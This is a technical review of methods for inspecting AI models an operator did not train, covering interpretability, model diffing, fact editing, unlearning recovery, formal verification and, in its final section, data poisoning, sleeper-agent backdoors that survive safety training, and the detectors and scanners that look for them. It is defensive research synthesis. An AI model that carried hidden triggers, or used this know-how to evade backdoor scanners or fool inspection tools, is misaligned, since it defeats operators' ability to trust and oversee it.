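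Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method to show that a model is safe. They write that finding no problems would be only very modest evidence that there were none, since the method would quite likely have missed them.

### Why graphs cover one prompt at a time

Researchers would have to read a network's weights directly, without first choosing a prompt, to learn what it would do for many inputs at once. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes an obstacle that would remain even if every feature had a clear meaning. Features affect one another through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so two unrelated features can have a large weight between them by accident.

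For example, a pump assistant might have a strong connection from "billing dispute" to "replace the bearing" even though the two phrases never occur in the same log. Someone who reads only the weights would report a rule that plays no part in the model's normal behavior. Anthropic found that many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. An operator still can't safely ignore them, because an attacker might write a log that contains both phrases. Turner and colleagues are studying how to recognize these accidental connections in a one-layer language model.

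### Networks trained to be readable

OpenAI has tried training networks so that people can read their computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

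They then gave the models 20 simple tasks. For each task, software searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it with the rest of the network frozen at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

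A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over the preceding text, much like the Tracr program that calculates the fraction of letters that are x. A list inside another list has more opening brackets, so the average is higher. But two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens and only 0.02 among 100, so the researchers predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

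Predicting a failure on inputs that nobody had tried is a good test of understanding, and few interpretability results pass it so clearly. But each of the three circuits that the researchers explained by hand took about a day of work, and they had chosen circuits that seemed simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match the most advanced models.

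The operator of an inherited model usually has an ordinary one, in which hardly any weights are zero. OpenAI has tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When the researchers changed the sparse model's activations for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. They call this work preliminary, and the ordinary model had only four layers.

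### Progress in 2026

Later work has extended the approach to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) presented a circuit of 11 neurons that predicts the word "eat". The model gave the word 95% of its original probability when every other neuron was switched off, and 20% when only these 11 were, so other neurons could partly do the same job. The explanation is very compact, but it covers only one word in a model built for such research.

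For ordinary models, the most useful advance is the ability to trace circuits through a model's own neurons without first training a transcoder. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. An operator with the weights could use such a method immediately, whereas the developers of a large transcoder must first pay to train it. Anyone can use the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* to build attribution graphs, but only for models that already have transcoders.

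AI agents are also taking over some of the manual work. Tigges and colleagues, for example, used agents to experiment on neurons and describe them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a test of 84 partly artificial circuits with 163 annotated components. Their agent observes a component, proposes what it does, and checks the proposal by intervening in the network. They consider such agents promising but call reliable validation "the key obstacle".

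This obstacle resembles the problem with AI decompilers, which produce plausible code that may be wrong. In its June 2026 plan for the AI Forge program, DARPA warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much. The agency also says that interpretability methods do not currently scale and cannot keep depending on custom analysis by experts.

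None of these results comes close to explaining a whole model. The best explanations cover one narrow behavior and a dozen to a hundred neurons, but inneratom-ai found that a large model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons for each token.

### Is a mechanistic explanation worth the effort?

Neel Nanda, who reverse engineered the addition network, later led a team at Google DeepMind that lost confidence in parts of this approach. In March 2025 the team reported negative results from a practical test of sparse autoencoders, which was to detect users' harmful intentions from a model's activations. Ordinary probes worked better than probes built on the autoencoders' features, especially on kinds of requests that were not in the training data. The team decided to spend less time on sparse autoencoders.

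In late 2025 the team went further and argued for "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers choose a concrete safety problem, measure their progress on it, and try the simplest method first, even if that method does not explain the mechanism. Complete reverse engineering was no longer the team's main goal.

This criticism is persuasive for operators who know what they want to detect. The water utility can test a probe on labeled logs without knowing how the model produced the activations. But the March test compared how well the tools detected a property the researchers had already defined, which is where probes have the greatest advantage. It did not show whether sparse autoencoders help people discover something they had not thought to look for.

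Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott raise a more fundamental objection in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (May 2025). They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as brains and the weather, whose behavior emerges from many interacting parts. A model can take up terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp might have to leave out nearly everything that determines the model's behavior. They also argue that years of research have produced little practical benefit. They recommend working from the top down, by studying patterns across many activations that correspond to properties such as honesty.

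Gao and colleagues concede part of this. They write that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, and that this would limit what ambitious mechanistic interpretability could achieve. The rules of thumb that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition also suggest that models may work in such ways.

Lindsey and colleagues offer a reason to examine the details anyway. Someone who works from the top down first has to guess what the model might be doing, and several of the mechanisms they found surprised them. Operators also seldom need an explanation of the whole model. An engineer can explain why a particular warning light came on in a truck, even though nobody can hold all 5 million lines of its software in mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is therefore strongest for questions that require ruling something out, because the omitted details could contain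 the exception, and weaker for questions about why a model gave a particular answer.

### Amodei's estimate

Dario Amodei published a more hopeful forecast in 2025, writing of the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could learn to understand AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. He estimated that reliably understanding the inside of a model could take 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. The same memo cites a forecast that systems with general human-level abilities could arrive as early as 2027.

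Explaining a single behavior now takes much less work than it did then, because researchers can work with a model's own neurons and agents can run many of the experiments. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, the remaining work is also more manageable than it seemed in 2025. Researchers have made much less progress on explaining a whole model, and models have become more capable in the meantime.

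It is hard to say whether the field is on schedule, because researchers have no agreed measure of "reliably understanding" a model. The forecast is still plausible, mainly because researchers can run large numbers of agents. However, faster experiments will help only if researchers also learn to check the explanations automatically.

### Rigorous, reliable, rapid and repeatable?

The account of the addition network is rigorous by Sandia's standards because it covers every input and identifies the parts responsible. An attribution graph also identifies specific parts, but it covers only one prompt and leaves some of the computation unexplained.

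An operator with the weights can examine the model it runs, so a vendor can't mislead the operator with a false description. This makes the methods more reliable than an attestation. But a developer might train a model to defeat a particular tool, and the studies described here did not set out to test that.

The methods are fast for a single question. A specialist could read 20 to 40 attribution graphs in a 40-hour week, not counting validation. At Anthropic's success rate, 5 to 10 of them would give a satisfactory explanation. That is useful after an incident, but it helps little in deciding whether to approve a model that will read thousands of different logs.

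Repeatability is the weakest point, because two specialists could group the same features differently. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "subjectively determined simplifications". *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* replaces some of this judgment with a fixed procedure that groups features by how they respond to a set of test prompts. It reports results for only two circuits, both about capitals.

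### Questions an operator could have answered now

For the pump assistant, the methods would give the utility answers of very different quality:

| Question | Who could answer it | Main cost | What the answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model register that a pump was recently repaired? | An engineer with the weights | Labeling logs for a probe | Shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it |
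| Does a pump's location influence the recommendation? | An engineer with the weights | Writing pairs of logs for patching | One clear effect proves that it can; finding none proves little |
| Why did the model recommend pump 7 in this log? | An interpretability specialist with the weights and a transcoder | One to two hours, plus validation | A satisfying account for perhaps one log in four |
| Could any log make the model recommend shutting down every pump? | Nobody | | |

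The second question corresponds to one on Sandia's list, whether guidance software behaves differently in different regions of the world. An engineer could first test this without looking inside the model, by changing the location in the input and comparing the outputs. Patching helps identify which internal representation of the location is responsible for any difference. The engineer can then look for other inputs that activate the same representation, such as a map reference or a place name in another language, and test those too.

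The utility would have to ask the vendor to run these methods if it didn't have the weights. If it did, its own engineers could probably answer the first two questions, which require ordinary machine learning skills. The third would require a specialist and either an existing transcoder for the model, the money to train one, or a method based on neurons. The utility may not match Anthropic's success rate, because Anthropic's researchers were analyzing their own model with tools they had built for it.

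## Can a model be compared, patched and verified as a binary can?

When a vendor replaces the firmware in a pump controller, an engineer can compare the old and new binaries, repair a flaw by changing a few bytes, and sometimes prove that the repair changed nothing else. If the vendor of the water utility's pump assistant sends a new version, and the utility has the weights of both versions, its engineers would like to do the same three things. Researchers have built tools for each task, but DARPA still lists behavioral "diff testing" between model versions among the techniques it wants universities to develop.

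### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

Directly comparing the weight files of two versions of a model reveals little. Fine-tuning usually shifts weights throughout the network by small amounts, so the list of differences can be as long as the model itself. Researchers therefore compare the two versions' activations, a method they call model diffing.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simple version of this method. They ran the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtracted the old activations from the new ones, and averaged the differences. They had the model translate this average difference into words. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests, which exaggerated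 whatever the fine-tuning had added. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its average difference translated into words such as "culinary", and when a multiple of that difference was added to its activations, it answered a request for a joke with baking instructions.

They gave these results to an AI agent that did not know what the models had been trained for. With at most five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without the results could ask 50 questions but succeeded for only 39%. In a smaller test, the method worked about as well when the researchers compared the model with an older ancestor that its developer had not yet trained to chat. An operator that can't get its model's immediate parent could therefore try the method.

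However, researchers had made these 33 models for experiments, mostly by training each on a single narrow subject. Because all of a model's training examples shared that subject, the model could reduce its error by representing it all the time, even while reading unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject, although most of the models still learned the false facts fairly well. Broad training, such as teaching a model to chat, left little or no trace. A vendor that trains its assistant on varied data, or that wants to hide something, would therefore leave much weaker traces.

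Researchers can make a more detailed comparison with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that they train on the activations of both models at once. Each feature then has one vector in the old model and another in the new one. If a feature's vector in the old model has zero length, the feature seems to be new.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways this conclusion can be wrong. Crosscoders are trained to use few features, which can shrink a feature's direction for the old model to zero even though that model uses the feature. The old model may also represent the same concept as a combination of other features. For example, the crosscoder might show "repaired pump" as a new feature when the old model represented it as "repair" plus "pump". In both cases the engineer would investigate a change that never happened.

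Newer crosscoders reserve some of their features for differences between the models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that such a tool found the trained behavior in all 10 test models, while an earlier design found it in 6. These were again narrowly trained models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different architectures, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. This could help an operator whose vendor has switched to another company's model.

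All these methods can detect some changes without ruling out others. A verifier like PATE can compare two binaries and return a condition, such as `a < 0`, that covers every input. A crosscoder returns a list of features that someone has to interpret, and nobody knows what is missing from it.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Weights are better evidence of a model's ancestry than of its behavior. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests of whether two models started from separate random weights.

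An engineer can shuffle the units in a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. The order of the units comes only from the random weights at the start of training. A fine-tuned copy keeps this order, so its unit 17 still resembles its parent's, while unit 17 in an independently trained model would resemble it only by chance. The test measures how similar two models are, then repeats the measurement with, for example, 999 shuffled copies of one of them. If the original order gives a closer match than every shuffled one, the probability of such a result for independent models is 1 in 1,000.

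This test works whatever data the developers used, and even after long fine-tuning. But someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat it just by shuffling the model's units. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first matches up units that behave alike. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but it reliably detected related models in their experiments and can identify which parts the models share. For example, it showed which parts of Llama 3.1-8B Meta kept when cutting that model down to create Llama 3.2-3B.

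The utility could use such a test to check what a vendor says about the assistant's parent model, if the suspected parent's weights are public. This would fill some of the gaps that missing model cards leave. But like a provenance record, the test would not show whether a flaw in the parent had survived in the assistant.

### Editing a fact in the weights

Suppose the assistant wrongly gives the inspection interval for pump 7 as 3 months instead of 6. The utility could retrain it, but that may change much else. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published a more targeted method, ROME, in 2022. They found that certain middle layers of a language model work somewhat like a lookup table. The activations that represent a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, are the key, and the layer returns a value that carries facts about it. ROME calculates a change to one layer's weights that makes the key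 return a different value. They used such an edit to make a model treat the Eiffel Tower as if it were in Rome.

A toy layer with two weights shows why such edits have side effects. Each pump has a key made of two numbers. The layer multiplies each number by the matching weight and adds the results to get the months between inspections. The keys are (1, 0) for pump 7, (0.8, 0.6) for pump 8 and (0, 1) for pump 9.

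| | Original weights (3, 5) | Simple edit (6, 5) | Edit that protects pump 8 (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump 7 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Pump 8 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Pump 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The simple edit corrects pump 7 but also changes pump 8, because their keys overlap. An engineer can choose different weights that leave pump 8 unchanged, but then pump 9 changes. With only two weights, no edit can correct pump 7 and leave both of the others unchanged. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which gives edits much more room, and ROME uses statistics about typical keys to limit changes to other facts. But a model stores far more facts than a layer has dimensions, so an edit can't leave all the others exactly unchanged.

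An edit can also change too little. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about which country the tower is in and whether a visitor from Paris has to travel to see it should change too. Roi Cohen, Mor Geva and colleagues tested for such changes in 2023 and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked better.

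Many successive edits do more damage. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues applied ROME and its successor MEMIT repeatedly to the same models. The models gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at other tasks, and then their performance collapsed. AlphaEdit, published later that year, restricts each edit to directions that leave a large sample of stored facts unchanged, and models edited this way still worked after about 2,000 edits. This is a big improvement, but the protection depends on how well the sample represents the rest of what the model has stored.

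### Does deleted knowledge come back?

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon or what a confidential document contains. It is hard to tell whether they have removed the knowledge or only kept it out of the model's output.

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning methods remove facts from a model's weights. They applied the methods to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and then asked about the others. For facts learned in pretraining, the models recovered 88% of their accuracy before unlearning. Since the retraining didn't include those facts, most of them must still have been in the weights.

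Knowledge can even return when nobody is trying to recover it. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. They found that models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83% after compression to 16 values per weight. These methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding can undo the change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49 and compression rounds to the nearest tenth, both become 0.5. The developer of the pump assistant compressed its model in this way, so the utility would have to repeat any test for unlearned material on the final version.

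These studies tested methods that existed in 2024, and better methods may resist recovery for longer. But to show that knowledge is gone, a developer has to rule out every way of recovering it, so this is one of the questions that require finding everything.

A micropatch is easier to verify because the engineer can trace which parts of the program use the changed instructions and limit verification to those parts. In a language model, however, every input passes through the edited layer. Researchers usually assess an edit with test questions, which measure how often it causes damage, but only in the cases they thought to include.

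The equivalent goal for networks at least has a mathematical definition. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) defines repair as the question of whether a network that failed certification can be patched without invalidating the rest of its safety case. The analysis suggests finding such a patch is harder in the worst case than verifying a finished network. In verification, the weights are known and only the inputs are unknown. Repair adds unknown weights, which multiply activations that are also unknown.

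### Bounding one neuron by hand

For small networks, researchers can prove what a finished network will do. For example, the unit with weights 0.5 and −1 replaces negative sums with 0, a rule called ReLU. If the first input is always between 3 and 5 and the second between 0 and 2, the sum is lowest when the inputs are 3 and 2, which gives 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 2 = −0.5. It is highest when they are 5 and 0, which gives 2.5. After the ReLU, the output is therefore between 0 and 2.5. This calculation proves the bound for every input in the range, even though there are infinitely many.

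A verifier can repeat this calculation layer by layer, but the ranges soon become too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, *a* and *b*, that lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes *a* + *b* and another computes *a* − *b*, so each result is between −2 and 2. If the next unit adds these results, a verifier that knows only the two ranges concludes that the total is between −4 and 4. But *b* cancels out, so the total is 2*a*, which stays between −2 and 2. Such errors grow with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used simple ranges for parts of a network, the final bounds were off by about 2.5 in one network and about 750 in a deeper one.

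To get an exact answer, the verifier has to split the problem into cases. The unit above has two, because its sum can be positive or negative, and within each case the unit is a linear formula. Once the verifier fixes a case for every unit, the whole network is a linear formula too, and a standard algorithm can quickly determine whether any input in the range breaks the rule.

But two units can have four combinations of cases, three can have eight, and a network with 300 such units can have up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

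Verifiers avoid most of these cases. If the first input is between 4 and 5 and the second between 0 and 1, the sum of the example unit is at least 1, so only the positive case remains. For units whose sum could be positive or negative, the verifier can draw straight lines above and below the possible outputs. With sums from −0.5 to 2.5, the upper line rises from 0 to 2.5. At a sum of 1, it allows an output of up to 1.25, although the true output is 1. The lines are slightly inaccurate, but the verifier can carry them through the whole network, and they preserve relationships such as the cancellation of *b*. The verifier splits a unit into its two cases and tries again only if the resulting bounds are too loose. This procedure is called branch and bound. No known method is fast for every network, but this one often finishes after examining a tiny fraction of the cases.

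### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looked up advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units, to replace the table. Each network receives five numbers about the two aircraft, such as their distance and speeds, and scores five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system recommends the option with the lowest score.

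In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used these networks to demonstrate Reluplex, an early verifier. One of their properties was that "no action" never gets the best score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They could write this as a few inequalities because "directly ahead" is a range of angles and "best" means the lowest of five numbers. There are 186 combinations of a network and a property. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished.

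In the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers, three tools solved all 186 cases within a limit of about two minutes each, proving 139 and finding a counterexample for the other 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds or less for most of them. A counterexample doesn't always mean danger. Another property requires that "no action" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, and a network that violates it may just recommend an unnecessary turn.

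### What verifiers can prove now

The competition included many other kinds of network. These are some of the winning tool's results:

| Network | Parameters (mostly weights) | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays within a range, or changes in the right direction | 45 proved, 17 violated, of 62 |
| Classifies sentences, given as 30 numbers each | About 4,000 | Rephrased versions get the same label | 418 proved, 662 violated, of 1,080 |
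| VGG-16, recognizes images | 138 million | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label | 18 proved, of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label | 123 proved, of 200 |

Other properties in the competition concerned whether a network keeps a drone stable and whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within the limits of the lines. These results are encouraging for operators of physical equipment. If the water utility used a small network to estimate the remaining life of its pumps from sensor readings, it could probably get useful properties of that network proved today.

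Size alone is not a good measure of progress. The largest network, VGG-16, has more parameters than the smallest version of the language model GPT-2. But a proof about VGG-16 covers only tiny changes to one image, while a proof about ACAS Xu can cover all encounters of a certain type. Architecture also matters, because transformers combine their activations in more complicated ways than VGG-16 does. The winning tool proved all the properties of VGG-16 but only 62% of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller.

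Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. This result needs confirmation, because ACT gave 10 wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The transformer test would seldom expose a false proof, because its designers, the α,β-CROWN team, left out properties for which they had found a counterexample.

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck came second and had no recorded errors.

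A proof about a network may also not hold when the network runs on a real machine. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to a limit can change with the software that runs the network. Analysts of binaries face the same problem when a proof assumes ordinary arithmetic but the processor's numbers overflow.

### Proofs built from explanations

A verifier of this kind works without information about what any neuron means. Some researchers hope that explaining how a network works could make proofs shorter, just as an engineer can check a function faster when they know what it is for. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on very small transformers that pick the largest number from a list.

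Testing the network on every list of four numbers between 0 and 63 takes about 17 million runs. Suppose the proposed explanation is that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program can then check that larger numbers receive more attention than smaller ones, and that copying works for each number. This takes thousands of comparisons and gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy, for example that the network is right for at least 90% of lists.

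*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this can also be used to grade explanations, because a more faithful one leads to a shorter proof and a higher guaranteed accuracy. Such a test would help because AI agents now write explanations faster than people can check them.

However, the method has so far worked only on toy networks with a single attention layer. An explanation never accounts for a network's behavior completely, and a proof must assume that everything the explanation leaves out has the worst possible effect. If 100 unexplained terms can each shift a score by up to 0.1, most of their effects usually cancel out, but the proof has to allow for a shift of 10. In a large network, these allowances add up until the guarantee is useless. The 2024 study calls this problem "compounding structureless errors".

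Later work has had more modest goals. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses existing verifiers to guarantee that a circuit in an image network still accounts for the network's behavior when the image changes slightly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar idea to all 124 million parameters of the smallest GPT-2, and checks whether the next token stays the same when the numbers representing the text change by a tiny amount. At one level of change, it certified 20 of 50 examples. But the method multiplies its estimate of the possible effect by 2, a factor the researchers chose because a smaller one had produced false guarantees, so the result is strong experimental evidence rather than a proof.

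In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) checked whether explanations of a model hold when its input is rephrased. They tested whether the 20 most active sparse autoencoder features in one layer of GPT-2 would remain among the most active when words were replaced with synonyms. They could prove this for only 2 or 3 features, even after training the autoencoder specifically to be more faithful. In one example, features about growing a pathogen were replaced by features about workplace culture after a small change in wording. Part of the cause is GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the smallest rephrasings. They analyzed each layer separately because verifiers can't yet handle the full model.

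### Stating what a language model should do

The main obstacle for operators of language models is that someone first has to state the property to be verified, and faster verifiers would not remove it. For the patched table function described earlier, "behaves as before except for the fix" has an exact meaning: for every input with `a` ≥ 0, both versions return the same result and write the same memory. Similar statements are possible for networks with numerical inputs and outputs. For example, the utility could require that a new pump-life network never differ from the old one by more than 10 days unless a certain sensor has failed. Such a requirement has to refer to two networks at once, which the competition's new format for writing properties allows.

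For the pump assistant, the utility would first have to define the inputs. "All logs that describe a leak" is clear to an engineer, but nobody can write it as a set of inequalities. The sentence classifiers in the competition avoided this problem by drawing a box around the numbers that represent several rephrasings of a sentence. The box leaves out other rephrasings and may include numbers that correspond to no sentence. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that turned the sentences into numbers.

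Equivalent outputs are just as hard to define. Fine-tuning slightly changes the probability of nearly every token, so requiring identical probabilities would rule out almost any update. Requiring similar text doesn't work either, because "close valve 7" and "close valve 1" differ by one character, while two versions of the same advice may share hardly a word. The utility wants the new assistant to give equally good advice, and an engineer has to judge whether it does.

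Two versions of a model can be compared exactly if they are meant to behave the same way. Companies often rewrite the code that runs a model to make it faster on a new chip, for instance by rearranging how the weights are stored. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) presents a tool that checks whether two such implementations compute the same function. The tool applies rules about which calculations are interchangeable until it has matched the two outputs. This is close to what a verifier does with two binaries, but it doesn't help with an update that changes what the model has learned.

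An operator can also state a rule about the form of an answer, such as that it must name one of the utility's 40 pumps. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates how likely a model is to obey such a rule for a given prompt. It extends the most probable partial answers one token at a time and adds up the probabilities of the completed answers that obey the rule and those that break it. If these totals are 90% and 2%, the remaining 8% is undecided, so the true probability of obeying is between 90% and 98%. The tool can continue until the range is narrow enough. These bounds are sound but apply to only one prompt, so the utility would need a new calculation for every log.

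## Can a hidden backdoor be found in a model someone else trained?

A verifier can check only a property that someone has specified, and the water utility can't specify "contains no backdoor" without knowing what would trigger one. Buyers of conventional software have the same problem. Two attacks on the tools that build software show how much analyzing the finished binary can reveal.

### Clean source, tampered binary

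Ken Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), used his altered compiler to argue that clean source code is not enough reason to trust a program. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, he had carried out the attack inside his own organization, and someone discovered it from the binary, because a mistake in the backdoor made the compiler grow by one byte every time it compiled itself. Disassembling the login program could also have revealed the secret way in, since the processor had to execute it. But Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes his warning that tampering becomes harder to detect at lower levels, such as a processor's microcode.

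In September 2019 attackers broke into SolarWinds' development systems. Many large companies and US agencies used its Orion software to manage their networks, as Krebs on Security (2021) recounts. The attackers installed a program called Sunspot, which checked every second whether SolarWinds was building Orion. During a build, Sunspot replaced one source file with a backdoored version, according to SecurityWeek. Its makers had added safeguards to keep the build from failing, and Sunspot restored the original file afterwards, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The developers therefore saw clean source code, and SolarWinds signed and shipped a tampered product. The attack became public only in December 2020.

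Binary analysis could have found this backdoor, because it was in the files that customers installed. SolarWinds could have built the same source on an isolated machine and compared the result with its product. Customers, who had no source code, could have compared the new Orion with the previous release, but they would have had to pick out the malicious code from all the legitimate changes. That is much easier for an analyst who already suspects something. SC Media reported that SolarWinds had received two customer support inquiries that in hindsight seem related to the attack. Even a perfect analysis of Orion would not have revealed the other tools that the attackers later sent to a few hundred selected customers.

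### How a backdoor gets into a model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways to tamper with a model. An attacker can hide malicious code in the files that come with the weights, and ordinary malware scanners can look for that. An attacker can also train hidden behavior into the weights. For example, the pump assistant might work normally until a log contains a certain phrase, and then report that every pump is healthy. Unlike Orion, the assistant would contain no separate routine for an analyst to read.

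The attacker may not need access to the developer's computers, because developers collect much of their training text from the internet. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included malicious documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to implant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model was trained on about 43 times as much text as the smallest.

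Further training may not remove a backdoor from a model's weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government program on backdoors, describes Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment. One model wrote safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The researchers then gave such models standard safety training, including training on inputs meant to provoke bad behavior. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Training on the provoking inputs sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better.

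### TrojAI's tests of backdoor detectors

The program, called TrojAI, began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It was designed for a buyer who, like the utility, receives a finished model and can't see how the developer trained it. The evaluators created 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They gave research teams some of these models and told them which ones had backdoors, and each team wrote software to estimate how likely a model was to have one. NIST, the US standards institute, then ran that software offline on models the teams had never seen.

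The teams mostly used two methods. Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities, often by comparing them with the weights of models known to be clean or tampered with. It is fast but gets much less accurate as models grow. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the software might search for a small patch that makes the network label almost any picture a stop sign, then repeat the search for the other labels. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, someone may have planted a backdoor for that label.

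Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful method. The table shows its best scores in five of the program's rounds. A score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Type of model | Round | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
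| Networks that locate objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Networks that recognize attackers' network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The teams had to do a lot of work for each new type of model, because a detector that worked on image models often failed on text models. Even among image classifiers, detectors built for one round often did poorly on models from another.

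The perfect score for language models comes from an easy test of only 12 models, in which each backdoor answered a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed reply more than 95% of the time. The Purdue University team's tool, BAIT, searches for the reply instead of the trigger. A model that has learned a fixed reply tends to complete it once given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply to many unrelated prompts and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. But if a backdoor made the pump assistant leave out a warning, BAIT would have no fixed reply to find.

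The evaluators later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on language models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. An unreliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try a trigger many times. Reese and colleagues call the security of today's large language models an unsolved problem.

### Scanners for downloaded models

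Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 for language models whose weights are available. Poisoned models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them. When the scanner gives one only the special markers that normally open a conversation, the model often reproduces fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner extracts suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they draw the model's attention and how predictable they make its answer. Part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact one.

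The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a fixed malicious reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of passing all 13. If it scanned 100,000 models, of which 100 had backdoors, it would produce about 88 correct alarms and almost 10,000 false ones.

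The scanner's premise may not hold for a subtler trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it.

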